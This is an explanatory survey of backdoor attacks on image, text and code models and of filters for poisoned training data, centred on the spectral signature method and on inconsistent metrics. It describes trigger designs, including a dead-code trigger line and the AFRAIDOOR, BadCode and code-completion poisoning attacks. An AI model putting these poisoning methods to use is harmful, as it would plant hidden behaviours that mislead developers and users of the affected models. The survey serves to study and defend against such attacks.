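# Backdoor attacks and the detection of poisoned training data in image, text and code models

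## What is a backdoor, and how is the detection of poisoned data measured?

A backdoor is a behaviour that a machine-learning model learns in training and shows only when its input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. On other inputs, the model works normally. An attacker can install a backdoor by adding altered examples to the training data, because developers collect much of that data from places where anyone can publish, such as public code repositories. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) trace the attack on deep neural networks to 2017 work by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, and propose one of the best-known defences, a filter that looks for the planted examples in the model's internal activations.

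Researchers first built poisoned-data filters for image classifiers and later applied them to text and source code. Results are hard to compare across these fields because researchers use the same terms differently. "5% poisoned" can mean 250 examples or more than 25,000, and "false positive rate" has two incompatible meanings.

### How a planted example becomes a behaviour

CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, has 50,000 training images, 5,000 for each of ten labels such as "bird" and "automobile". A classifier uses a large number of adjustable parameters to predict an image's label from its pixels. In supervised training, a loss function measures how far each prediction is from the correct label, and the training procedure makes small changes to the parameters to reduce the total loss. The model computes its prediction layer by layer, producing an intermediate vector at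 each layer. The vector at a late layer is the image's representation, and images that the model treats alike tend to have similar representations.

Now suppose that an attacker takes a photograph of a plane, turns one pixel near the bottom right corner grey, changes the label to "bird", and adds several hundred such images to the training set. This is one of Tran and colleagues' own examples. The grey pixel is the trigger, "bird" is the target, and each doctored image is a poisoned example. (The labels here are plainly wrong. In a clean-label attack, the attacker doctors only images that already belong to the target class, so a person who checks the labels finds nothing amiss.)

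Training minimises the loss on the clean and poisoned examples together, without distinguishing between them. A model can do well on both by recognising planes as before and treating the grey pixel as strong evidence of a bird. Tran and colleagues' backdoored models still classified about 92–93% of ordinary test images correctly, the same as a model trained on clean data, so a normal accuracy test does not reveal the backdoor.

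Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi (2020), in *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code*, give a definition that covers programs as well as pictures. A backdoor is a pair of functions: $t$, which inserts the trigger into an input $x$, and $r$, which turns the correct output $y$ into the one that the attacker wants. For the plane, $t$ greys the pixel and $r$ returns "bird" whatever the true label. For a model $F$ and data drawn from a distribution $D$, the attack success rate is

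$$\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\,F(t(x)) = r(y)\,].$$

### What the attacker controls

The weakest attacker can only contribute data. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2023) describe an attacker who creates or edits repositories on a platform such as GitHub, perhaps pays a promotion service to make them more visible, and waits for a developer to collect them. The developer then chooses, trains and tests the model. Assumptions about this attacker's knowledge differ. Tran and colleagues assume the attacker knows the architecture and the training algorithm, while Yang and colleagues assume the attacker knows neither. *Backdooring Neural Code Search* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2023) likewise assumes no knowledge of either for its attack, BadCode, which moves vulnerable snippets up the results of a code search engine.

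The data-only "attacker" may be a developer protecting their own code. In *CoProtector*, Sun, Du and colleagues (2021) propose that open-source developers poison their own repositories in the same way an attacker would, with a notice attached, to deter companies from training on them without permission.

A more powerful attacker trains the model for the victim, or publishes a finished model for others to download. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes how such an attacker can rewrite the loss function of a language model, edit the vectors that represent chosen words, or directly alter the model's output representations. *You Autocomplete Me* (2020), a study of code completion, reports "model poisoning" and "data poisoning" separately. Filters for training data address attackers who control only the data. Someone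 who downloads a finished model usually has no training set to filter, and an attacker who controls the loss function could in principle train away the trace that a filter detects.

### Three jobs that all go by the name of detection

A developer who suspects a dataset has been poisoned wants to find the poisoned examples, discard them and retrain. The operator of a deployed model wants to know whether an incoming query contains a trigger. Someone choosing among trained models wants to know whether each one has a backdoor. These tasks require different information, and success at one is not evidence of success at another.

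The literature mixes methods that filter training data with methods that check live queries. *CodePurify* (2024), a defence for code models, has four baselines. Two, spectral signatures and activation clustering, filter training data by looking for outliers or clusters among the representations. The other two examine single inputs. ONION uses a language model to find words that disrupt the flow of a text, and OSeqL masks parts of a program and looks for outliers among the resulting predictions. Cheng and colleagues call both kinds of method "sample inspection" and reserve "model inspection" for diagnosing or repairing a model.

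A filter's output does not prove that a dataset contains poison. The standard spectral filter ranks examples by an outlier score and discards a fixed share of them, called the removal budget, which is usually 1.5 times the poisoning rate that the defender assumes. As Sun and colleagues point out in the CoProtector paper, it discards that share even when the dataset is clean. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) reports that the spectral filter's accuracy was 0.90 on data with no poison, which means that it flagged about one clean sample in ten.

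### What "5% poisoned" means

Let $N$ be the number of clean training examples, $n$ the number of those that belong to the target class, and $m$ the number of poisoned examples that the attacker adds. Then three different numbers can go by the name of poisoning rate:

- $m/n$, the poison relative to the clean examples of the target class;
- $m/(n+m)$, its share of the target class after the addition;
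- $m/(N+m)$, its share of the whole final dataset.

Tran and colleagues use $m/n$. Their 5% is 250 images against the 5,000 clean images of one CIFAR-10 class, which comes to 4.8% of the enlarged class and 0.5% of the dataset. (For the grey-pixel plane 250 images were too few by their own standard, an attack success rate of roughly 90%. It took 500.)

Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi define the poisoning rate $\varepsilon$ as $m/(N+m)$, the poisoned share of the final dataset. Reaching that share requires adding $\varepsilon N/(1-\varepsilon)$ examples, so they add a poisoned copy of each training example with probability $\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$. Their Java dataset has 489,600 training methods, so a 5% rate means about 25,800 additions. The CoProtector paper uses a third convention, $m/N$, under which "50%" poison makes up a third of the final data.

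| Data | Rate as stated | Clean examples | Poisoned examples added | Share of final dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images | 5% | 50,000 (5,000 in the target class) | 250 | 0.5% |
| Java methods | 5% | 489,600 | about 25,800 | 5% |
| Java functions with comments | 50% | 394,471 | about 197,200 | 33% |

The two experiments at "5%" thus differ tenfold in the share of the dataset that is poisoned and a hundredfold in the number of poisoned examples. If an attacker poisoned 5% of the whole CIFAR-10 dataset, with a single target class, they would add about 2,600 images to that class's 5,000 clean ones, and more than a third of the class would be poison. A filter that works class by class would face a very different problem. Many code tasks have no obvious equivalent of the target-class rate, because the output is a sequence of words, such as a method name or a summary, and the data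 isn't divided into a few classes.

This all assumes that the attacker adds examples. If the attacker alters existing ones instead, the total stays at $N$ and the dataset rate is $m/N$.

### Measuring the attack

The attack success rate should be compared with a baseline, because clean models make mistakes too. In one of Tran and colleagues' experiments with the target "cat", a model trained on clean data classified 8.0% of the triggered images as cats. After filtering, the rate was 8.3%, which is hardly evidence that a backdoor survived. For text classifiers, researchers often use the label flip rate, which counts only triggered inputs whose true class differs from the target.

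When a model outputs a ranking, whether an attack counts as successful depends on a cut-off. The stronger version of BadCode raised its snippets from about 47% of the way down the list of results to about 11% on average, but only 1.58% of them reached the top five, compared with 40% when the snippet started in eleventh place.

### Measuring the filter

A filter removes some training examples and keeps the rest, and both groups contain clean and poisoned examples. Every common measure of detection is a ratio calculated from the four resulting counts. In one run, CoProtector added 50% poison to 394,471 clean pairs of code and comment, and the spectral filter discarded 295,853 pairs. The reported figures imply that about 186,400 of the discarded pairs were poisoned and 109,500 were clean, and that the filter kept about 285,000 clean pairs and 10,800 poisoned ones.

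| Measure | Definition | Value in this run |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | poisoned removed / all poisoned | 94.5% |
| False positive rate | clean removed / all clean | 28% |
| False discovery rate | clean removed / all removed | 37% |
| Negative predictive value | clean kept / all kept | 96% |

*CoProtector* calls the 37% a "false positive rate". *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (Le, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2025) uses the same term and defines it as the share of flagged examples that are clean. Statisticians call that the false discovery rate. The false positive rate is the share of clean examples that are flagged, which is very different. The 37% also makes the filter look worse than it was. The filter had a budget that made it discard 1.5 times as many examples as were poisoned, so even a perfect filter would have scored 33%. That budget accounts for most of the 109,500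 clean pairs that were lost.

Code papers don't all follow this usage. The BadCode paper reports a "false positive rate" of 7–10% and a recall of 5–9% for the spectral filter, and the first term probably has its ordinary meaning. If so, the filter did no better than chance, since a filter that discards examples at random has a recall equal to its false positive rate. Yang and colleagues define a "detection success rate" as the poisoned share of what the filter removed. When the filter removes 1.5 times as many examples as were poisoned, this share can't exceed 67%, yet they report averages above 99%, which look like recall.

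Summary scores can also mislead. If 1% of the dataset is poisoned, a filter that flags nothing is 99% accurate. The F1 score avoids this problem by combining recall with precision (the poisoned share of what the filter flags), but a filter that flags everything still scores above zero. The best spectral result in *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* is an F1 of 0.34 at 20% poisoning, where flagging every example would have scored 0.33.

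### Does the backdoor survive?

These ratios do not show whether a model trained on the filtered data still has the backdoor, which is what a defender most wants to know. Testing this requires retraining the model on the filtered data and attacking it again. Some papers call the attack's success rate after filtering "ASR-D" or "Post-BD".

High recall doesn't guarantee a low attack success rate after filtering. In one of Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi's experiments on Java code, the filter caught 96% of the 25,800 poisoned methods, but it missed about 1,000 and the attack still succeeded 31.6% of the time. In one of Tran and colleagues' experiments, the filter missed 57 of 250 poisoned images, a recall of 77%, yet the attack success rate fell from 74.2% to 2.0%, against a baseline of 1.2%. The number of poisoned examples missed can't fully explain the difference, because the models and triggers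 also differ, but recall alone doesn't measure that number.

Retraining a model to measure a filter's effect takes a lot of compute, so Le and colleagues looked for a measure that could stand in for it. Across 252 combinations of attack and filter setting on code models, the rank correlation with the filter's true effect was 0.311 for recall and 0.761 for negative predictive value, where 1 is perfect agreement. This is a fair reason to report negative predictive value, but it can only do better than recall in comparisons across poisoning rates or numbers of removed examples, which Le and colleagues' study included. If the dataset, the amount of poison and the number of removed examples are all fixed, every filter keeps the same number of examples, and the poisoned ones among them are those it failed to remove, so the two measures must rank filters identically.

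The share of kept data that is clean is near 100% whenever poison is rare, so it is hard to tell a good outcome from a bad one by this measure. Le and colleagues filtered a training set for the code model Qwen2.5-Coder in which 1% of the data was poisoned, testing attacks with different kinds of trigger. In two of these runs, the kept data was 99.956% and 99.957% clean, but after retraining, one attack succeeded 25% of the time and the other 100%.

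## What does a trigger look like in an image, a sentence and a program?

An attacker wants a trigger that a model learns easily and that nobody notices in the training data. How easily a trigger can do both depends on the kind of data. A pixel's brightness can be changed very slightly, so a trigger in a photograph can be almost invisible. A word is either in a sentence or not, and the sentence has to read naturally. A program has to look plausible to a programmer and still run as before.

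### Patches and blends in images

The first backdoors in deep neural networks used a patch pasted over part of the picture. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) consider an attacker that is a company training a model for a client. The client has specified the architecture, so the company can't add a second network that detects the trigger and overrides the first, and a single network has to do both jobs. Training on poisoned data was enough to achieve this, though Gu and colleagues sometimes had to adjust the training settings, which this attacker can do.

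The simplest trigger in BadNets was one bright pixel in the bottom right corner of a handwritten digit, which is dark in every clean image. The paper tested all 90 ways of making one digit read as another. In the worst case, the attack failed on 0.09% of triggered images, and the error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. Some of the model's first-layer filters, which respond to small local patterns, appeared to detect only the trigger.

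They then put stickers the size of a Post-it note on photographs of American traffic signs. Depending on the sticker, the models classified 90–94% of the triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs. A real Post-it on a stop sign near their office had the same effect. The backdoor partly survived when they retrained the last layers on clean photographs of Swedish signs. The trigger lowered the retrained model's accuracy from 74.9% to 61.6%, while a model without a backdoor lost 2.5 points.

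The digit attack worked when triggered images made up 10% of the training data, but this is little evidence of the minimum needed, since an attacker who controls the training has no need to keep the number low. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, repeated the patch attack on CIFAR-10 with a black-and-white pattern of three by three pixels, and found it very effective with only 75 poisoned images, or 0.15% of the dataset. Tran and colleagues' single grey pixel needed 500 images, which suggests that the number needed depends heavily on the trigger, although the two experiments may differ in other ways.

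A patch is easy to see. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, instead spread the trigger thinly over the whole image. If $x$ is the original image and $k$ is the trigger pattern, the blended image is

$$\alpha k + (1-\alpha)x,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the trigger. The attacker can use a low $\alpha$ in the training data, where someone might look, and a higher one when activating the backdoor.

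Chen and colleagues tested this on a face recognition model with about 600,000 images of 1,283 people. They blended a pattern of random noise into 115 poisoned images at a strength of 0.2, which made it hard to notice. Although the model had learned the pattern from faint examples, it responded more reliably to stronger noise. Test images activated the backdoor 2% of the time at a strength of 0.1, 54% at 0.2 and 97% at 0.5.

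A person standing in front of a camera can't blend noise into their face, so Chen and colleagues also used glasses as a trigger. With 57 poisoned images of faces wearing digitally added glasses, the attack succeeded around 90% of the time, and a different pair of glasses never activated the backdoor. When the glasses were made faint in the training images, their design mattered. Purple sunglasses still worked with 57 images, but large black-framed reading glasses succeeded only 7% of the time, perhaps because they cover less of the face. Results also varied when five people wore real glasses. A pair of sunglasses worked every time for two of them with 40 poisoned images, half of which were real photographs, but didn't work every time for the others even with 200.

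The attack in the paper that needed the fewest poisoned images used five slightly noisy copies of a single photograph and succeeded in all ten trials. It also had the narrowest trigger, because only near-copies of that photograph activate the backdoor.

### Poisoned images with correct labels

All these poisoned images have the wrong label. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) calls such attacks "dirty-label", in contrast to clean-label ones. Turner and colleagues show that wrong labels make an attack easy to detect. They trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to rank the images in a CIFAR-10 training set by how well they fitted their labels. Of the 50,000 images, 100 were poisoned. The 300 worst fits included about 20 of the poisoned images, whereas a random 300 would on average include fewer than one. A person checking those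 300 would soon find an image with a clearly wrong label, such as a plane labelled "bird".

The obvious remedy, putting the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class, hardly works. With the trigger on a quarter of the target class, or 1,250 images, the attack success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten classes. The model can already recognise a bird by its beak and wings, so it gains little from learning that a pattern in the corner also goes with "bird".

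Turner and colleagues therefore made the poisoned images harder to classify before adding the trigger. One method uses a generative model to move a picture slightly towards another class. The other adds an adversarial perturbation, a small change to the pixels that raises a classifier's loss. A person still sees a bird, but the model can't easily use its features and relies on the trigger instead. With the second method, poisoning 75 images (1.5% of the target class) gave an attack success rate above 50% for half of the classes.

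Turner and colleagues also tested this explanation by measuring the model's loss on the poisoned images with the trigger removed. The loss stayed high throughout training, so the model was evidently classifying these images by the trigger. Adding a little random noise to make the images harder to recognise strengthened the attack, but adding a lot weakened it. They suggest that when an image has no clear features left, the model needs only a weak association with the trigger to classify it. That association is then too weak to outweigh the features of a clear photograph when the attacker adds the trigger to one.

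Faint triggers also work here, but they need more images. When the trigger changed pixel values by only 16 on a scale of 255, 75 images were no longer enough, but 300 were. Where this faint trigger succeeded more than 20% of the time, using a full-strength version at test time raised the rate to nearly 100%. *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption* (2019) also uses a fainter trigger in training than at test time, either a gradual change in brightness across a digit or a faint wave across a traffic sign. More recently, *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* added the trigger in the latent space of Stable Diffusion, the compressed form in which that image generator works, instead of in the pixels. The attack targets developers who mix generated pictures into their training data.

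These images still contain some form of the trigger, but *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash, 2020) describes an attack that keeps it out of the training data entirely. Suppose the attacker wants a model to classify any coffeepot with a certain patch as a Scottish deerhound. Each poisoned example is a correctly labelled photograph of a deerhound, with small pixel changes that give it nearly the same representation as a coffeepot with the patch. A model that learns to label this representation "deerhound" will then mislabel patched coffeepots, even though its training data contained none.

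Saha and colleagues attacked two-class classifiers by adding 100 poisoned images to 800 clean ones of the target class. Accuracy on triggered images from the other class fell from 98.7% to 43.7%, so the attack succeeded 56% of the time. A visible patch with wrong labels worked only slightly better in the same setting. With 400 poisoned images, the success rate fell from 69% for 20 classes to 36% for 1,000.

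This attack depends on the attacker knowing the representation in advance. That is realistic when the victim downloads a public model and retrains only its last layer, as in most of the experiments. When Saha and colleagues retrained three layers from scratch instead of one, the attack weakened, and accuracy on triggered images rose from 50% to 65%.

### Words, grammar and style

An attacker can't adjust the strength of a trigger this way in text. A text classifier reads a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and the attacker can't write anything halfway between two tokens.

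The simplest text triggers are an inserted rare word, a meaningless string of letters, or a whole harmless sentence, such as a remark about the weather in a film review. A model easily learns to associate a rare word with the attacker's chosen output because no clean example contradicts the association. The same is true of a bright pixel in a corner of an image that is otherwise always dark. But a stray word also makes the sentence less fluent, and the ONION defence looks for words that do this. A complete sentence reads better, but it may have nothing to do with the rest of the text, and if every poisoned example contains the same one, a search for repeated sentences will find it.

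Other attacks change the text that is already there. Yang and colleagues mention two kinds. One replaces words with synonyms, so that the trigger is a pattern of word choices, each of them unremarkable. The other replaces letters with characters that look the same, such as a Cyrillic "а" for a Latin "a". A reader sees the usual word, while the model receives different tokens. (Software that standardises characters can undo this, but it can't undo a synonym.)

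The trigger can also be a property of the whole sentence. In a syntactic attack, the poisoned examples share an unusual grammatical structure. Every poisoned review might open with a subordinate clause, as in "When the film ended, I was relieved." In a style attack, the examples share a writing style, such as that of the Bible or poetry. The examples need not share any words, so there is no suspicious string to search for.

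These triggers have drawbacks for the attacker. People sometimes write such sentences naturally, so an innocent review may activate the backdoor. A rewrite can also change the meaning of the text, and there is no obvious way to measure how much it changed, unlike with a small change to a pixel. If a lukewarm review becomes favourable, the experimenter can no longer tell whether the trigger or the content caused a "positive" prediction.

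Large language models make it easier to write clean-label poison. The attacker can have a model write new positive reviews in the chosen style and label them correctly, instead of altering existing reviews. The difficulty that Turner and colleagues found with images should arise here too. If a review is obviously positive, a classifier can learn the label from its content and will probably learn little from its style, so reviews with less obvious sentiment should make more effective poison.

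### Code that never runs

A trigger in code has to leave the program's behaviour unchanged, or tests and users might reveal it. This requirement is stricter than the fluency needed in a text trigger, but simple changes to code can meet it exactly, whereas an English paraphrase always leaves some doubt whether the meaning is the same.

Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi use dead code, which has no effect on what a program does. Their fixed trigger is the same statement at the start of every poisoned method:

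`if random() < 0: print("fail")`

The function `random()` returns a number between 0 and 1, so the condition is never true and the program never prints the message. However, the model processes the statement like any other sequence of tokens.

Anyone who notices this line can search for it and delete every copy. The grammatical trigger makes this harder by drawing the dead code from a probabilistic grammar, a set of rules with a probability for each choice. Each piece of dead code is an "if" or "while" statement whose condition compares the output of a function, such as a sine, a square root or a random number, with a value that makes the comparison false. The body contains code to print a message or raise an error, and the wording of the message also varies.

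The grammatical trigger worked about as well as the fixed one, although Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi had expected it to be harder to learn. They trained models to predict a method's name from its body, and the trigger was meant to make the models predict one chosen name. When they poisoned 1% of the dataset, the fixed trigger succeeded 93.6–99.9% of the time across two architectures and two programming languages. The grammatical trigger succeeded 94.6–97.2% of the time, so the models had learned something more general than a particular string.

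Compilers routinely delete dead code, but they can miss a trigger like this because they may only delete what they can prove will never run, and their analysis has to be fast. A compiler can easily detect that a block under `if false` never runs. To remove a block that runs only if $\sin(x) < -2$, it would have to prove that a sine is never below −1. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi report that clang/LLVM, a widely used industrial compiler, fails to do this even at its highest optimisation setting, as does JBMC, a tool that verifies Java programs.

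A better analysis could handle sines, but the attacker could choose a harder condition. No general method can decide for every program whether a given line will ever run. Models of source code also train on the text that programmers wrote, so a developer would need to remove dead code from the source itself, and some of it would be harmless leftovers from ordinary programming.

### Names that vary with the program

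Yang and colleagues' attack, AFRAIDOOR, renames a program's local variables and inserts no code. The program's behaviour stays the same as long as every occurrence of a variable gets the same new name and that name isn't already in use. To choose the names, the attacker first trains their own small model on clean data, then looks for names that push this model's output towards the target. The names therefore differ from one program to the next, which is why Yang and colleagues call the triggers adaptive.

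A backdoor can work without a recurring pattern. The names in AFRAIDOOR's poisoned programs have a shared effect on the attacker's small model, and the victim's model apparently learns to recognise that effect. The choice of names is similar to the adversarial perturbations that Turner and colleagues applied to images. They used the perturbation to make an image harder to classify and then added a separate trigger, whereas AFRAIDOOR uses the perturbation itself as the trigger.

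Yang and colleagues poisoned 5% of a training set of 300,000 Python functions and tested CodeBERT, PLBART and CodeT5. The attack success rate was 93.8–98.5%, compared with 100% for both kinds of dead code. The attacker's own model was a much simpler network than any of the three, so the attacker doesn't need to know which model the victim will train.

The attack that renames variables is harder to spot but succeeds slightly less often. Three programmers looked through samples of 375 functions for each type of trigger. They found all the examples with fixed triggers, 89% of those with grammatical triggers and 4% of those with renamed variables. One of them noticed the same error-handling statement three times and then used the editor's search to find the rest. With the renamed variables, he ended up flagging functions that looked messy.

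The gap is large enough to be convincing despite the small number of participants, but the statistics are less convincing. Yang and colleagues report a p-value below 0.01 for the difference in search times, yet the rank-sum test they name can't produce a value that low from three completion times per trigger.

### Static and dynamic targets

A backdoor also needs a target, the output the attacker wants the trigger to produce. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi distinguish two kinds. A static target is the same for every triggered input, such as "safe" from a malware detector. A dynamic target depends on what the correct output would have been. For example, a model that describes code might put the false claim "This method is thread safe" in front of an otherwise accurate description. A reader who finds the rest of the description correct may well believe the claim too.

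In their experiments the static target was the method name "create entry", and the dynamic target was the usual name with "new" in front. The dynamic target was much harder to install:

| Target | Data | Share of dataset poisoned | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | Java and Python | 1% | 94–100% |
| Dynamic | Java | 5% | 26–29% |
| Dynamic | Java | 10% | 59–70% |
| Dynamic | Python | 5% or 10% | 17–19% |

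Some dynamic targets are easy to learn. In one experiment on digits, Gu and colleagues trained a model to read each triggered digit as the next one up, and it did so more than 99% of the time. That model only had to learn ten substitutions. A method name can be any of a huge number of word sequences, and the model has to produce the right one and modify it. The attack also counts as a failure if the model adds "new" but gets another word of the name wrong, so the low rates for Python don't show that the trigger had no effect.

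### Summaries, search results and completions

The models in these experiments predict method names, a task that Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi call "code summarization". Yang and colleagues use that term for describing code in English and treat name prediction as a separate task. In their attack on description models, the target output was the sentence "This function is to load train data from the disk safely." An attacker could use such a backdoor to pass off malicious code as harmless to someone who relies on the summaries. The attacker would write the code, include the trigger and submit it to the model.

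In code search, by contrast, an innocent user writes the query. The BadCode attack puts its trigger in the name of a function or variable in the snippet that the attacker wants to promote. Its poisoned training pairs link this trigger to queries that contain a common word, such as "file". The attacker then only has to publish a vulnerable snippet containing the trigger and wait for someone to use that word in a search.

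In code completion, the victim may also supply the trigger. *You Autocomplete Me* describes attacks that make a completion model suggest an insecure setting, such as an outdated encryption mode, when a programmer has to choose one. The attacker can limit the effect to files from a particular project or developer, and features characteristic of those files then serve as the trigger. Such a trigger needn't look unusual, because it is code the victim would have written anyway.

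### How much poison the attacks needed

The number of poisoned examples in these experiments ranges from five to tens of thousands. The table compares some of the main attacks, with a static target for the code models. For the faces, the share of the target class is an estimate that assumes the target person had about 470 images, the average.

| Attack | Poisoned examples | Share of dataset | Share of target class | Attack success rate |
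|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses on faces (Chen and colleagues) | 57 | 0.01% | about 11% | about 90% |
| Blended noise on faces (Chen and colleagues) | 115 | 0.02% | about 20% | 97% |
| Clean-label images (Turner and colleagues) | 75 | 0.15% | 1.5% | over 50% for half of the classes |
| Hidden trigger, 20 classes (Saha and colleagues) | 400 | about 2% | about 27% | 69% |
| Dead code in Java (Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi) | about 4,900 | 1% | no classes | 94–100% |
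| Renamed variables in Python (Yang and colleagues) | about 15,000 | 5% | no classes | 94–99% |

In the attacks on face recognition, the poisoned images were a tiny share of the dataset but not of the target class. Chen and colleagues drew 90 images for each person in every pass through the training data. If the target person was typical, around ten of those 90 would have been poisoned in the attack with glasses.

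The lowest poisoning rate that Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi reported was 1 per cent, and at that rate the attack with a static target was already close to its maximum success rate. The table is therefore not evidence that code models need far more poison than image classifiers. Their results don't show whether 75 poisoned methods would have been enough.

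## How do spectral and clustering filters find poisoned examples?

Spectral and clustering filters can find poisoned examples without the defender having to guess whether the trigger is, say, a grey pixel, a turn of phrase or a renamed variable. The defender trains a model on all the suspect data, then compares its representations of examples that share a label. The filters work if the poisoned examples, which the model classifies by their trigger, have representations far enough from those of the clean examples.

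### The spectral signature algorithm

The filter that Tran and colleagues propose needs the training set, a model architecture and an upper bound $\varepsilon$ on the amount of poison. It has six steps:

1. Train the model on the whole suspect dataset.
2. Take one class, compute the representation $R(x_i)$ of each of its examples, and subtract the class average $\bar R$ from each.
3. Stack the centred vectors as the rows of a matrix and find its top right singular vector $v$, the unit vector along which the rows vary most.
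4. Give each example the outlier score $\tau_i = \big((R(x_i)-\bar R)\cdot v\big)^2$.
5. Discard the highest-scoring examples, up to 1.5 times the assumed amount of poison.
6. Do the same for every other class, then train a new model from scratch on the remaining data.

The score is squared because the sign of $v$ is arbitrary, so the poisoned examples can lie in either direction along it. In Le and colleagues' recent description of the algorithm for code models, it still runs on each label separately.

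The defender doesn't know which class is the target, so the algorithm removes examples from every class. Given an upper bound of 250 poisoned images in CIFAR-10, it discards 375 images from each of the ten classes. At least 3,500 of those 3,750 images are clean.

The method depends on step 1, which deliberately installs the backdoor. When Tran and colleagues scored the raw images instead, the signal was too weak to detect. Photographs of birds differ so much from each other that one grey pixel adds almost nothing to their variance. Training amplifies the pixel's effect because the pixel predicts the label so well. Simpler scores don't work well even on representations. When Tran and colleagues scored each vector by its length, or by its projection on a random direction, the scores of clean and poisoned images overlapped heavily.

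The representations came from a layer near the end of the network because the filter removed the most poison there on average. A defender can't choose a layer this way without knowing which examples are poisoned, but many of the other late layers also worked.

### How poison stretches a class

To see why the direction of greatest variance might be related to the poison, suppose that the clean representations in the target class have mean $\mu_D$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma_D$, and the poisoned ones have mean $\mu_W$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma_W$. For a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the variance along a unit vector $u$ is $u^\top\Sigma u$. Let $\varepsilon$ now be the poisoned share of the enlarged class, and let $\Delta = \mu_D-\mu_W$.

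The mean of the whole class is $\mu_F = (1-\varepsilon)\mu_D + \varepsilon\mu_W$. The clean mean is a distance $\varepsilon\lVert\Delta\rVert$ from it, and the poisoned mean is $(1-\varepsilon)\lVert\Delta\rVert$ away on the other side. Measured around $\mu_F$, the spread of the clean examples is therefore $\Sigma_D + \varepsilon^2\Delta\Delta^\top$, and that of the poisoned examples is $\Sigma_W + (1-\varepsilon)^2\Delta\Delta^\top$. Weighting each by its share of the class and adding them gives

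$$\Sigma_F = (1-\varepsilon)\Sigma_D + \varepsilon\Sigma_W + \big[(1-\varepsilon)\varepsilon^2 + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^2\big]\Delta\Delta^\top.$$

The bracket simplifies to $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$, so

$$\Sigma_F = (1-\varepsilon)\Sigma_D + \varepsilon\Sigma_W + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\Delta\Delta^\top.$$

The last term is the spectral signature. It adds a variance of $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$ along the line between the two means and none perpendicular to it. This variance grows with the square of the distance between the means and, when $\varepsilon$ is small, roughly in proportion to the fraction of poisoned examples. Doubling the distance therefore adds about as much variance as quadrupling that fraction.

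When Tran and colleagues added the poisoned planes to the bird class, the top singular value of the centred matrix rose from 1,194 to 1,613, while the second rose only from 1,116 to 1,207. For poisoned cars labelled as cats, the top value rose from 1,017 to 1,884.

### How far apart the groups must be

Tran and colleagues call the two groups $\varepsilon$-spectrally separable if a single threshold $t$ on the distance from the class mean, measured along the top direction $v$, nearly separates them:

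$$\Pr_{X\sim D}\big[\,|(X-\mu_F)\cdot v|>t\,\big]<\varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr_{X\sim W}\big[\,|(X-\mu_F)\cdot v|<t\,\big]<\varepsilon.$$

Tran and colleagues' remark that separability essentially guarantees the removal of all the poison is too strong. The definition allows a share $\varepsilon$ of the clean examples to score above the threshold, and because the clean group is much larger, that share contains almost as many examples as the entire poisoned group. These clean examples could all score higher than the poison. In that worst case, discarding the top $1.5\varepsilon$ of the class would remove only about half of the poison.

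Their main lemma gives a condition for separability. If neither group has a variance above $\sigma^2$ in any direction, it is enough that

$$\lVert\Delta\rVert^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}.$$

The proof first shows that $v$ points mostly along $\Delta$. The signature adds $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$ to the variance along $\Delta$, and the variance along $v$ is at least this large because $v$ is the direction of greatest variance. The spread within the two groups contributes at most $\sigma^2$, so the signature must contribute the rest, which is possible only if $v$ is close to the direction of $\Delta$. The proof then uses Chebyshev's inequality, which implies that at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of any distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ lies more than $\sigma/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ from its mean.

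When 5% of the examples are poisoned, the lemma requires a distance of 10.95σ between the clean and poisoned means. By the first part of the proof, at least 9.95σ of that distance lies along $v$. Taking 9.95σ, the clean mean is 0.50σ from the class mean along $v$, and the poisoned mean is 9.45σ from it. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most 5% of either group is more than 4.47σ from its own mean. So at least 95% of the clean examples are within 4.97σ of the class mean and at least 95% of the poisoned ones are more than 4.98σ from it, which leaves a narrow gap for a threshold.

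The lemma describes idealised distributions. For a finite sample, Tran and colleagues replace the 6 with a 10 and require enough examples relative to the number of dimensions.

| Poisoned share of the class | Sufficient distance (lemma) | Sufficient distance (finite sample) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 24.5σ | 31.6σ |
| 5% | 11.0σ | 14.1σ |
| 10% | 7.7σ | 10.0σ |

Tran and colleagues call the lemma's constants "somewhat arbitrary". One step of the published proof drops a factor of $1-2\varepsilon$. This doesn't affect the result when $\varepsilon$ is 1% or 5%, but at 10% the proof requires a separation between the means of about 8.6σ instead of 7.7σ.

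These distances are sufficient but not necessary, because Chebyshev's inequality holds for distributions of any shape, including ones with much heavier tails than a bell curve. The lemma also uses the largest variance in any direction, although only the variance along $v$ affects the filter.

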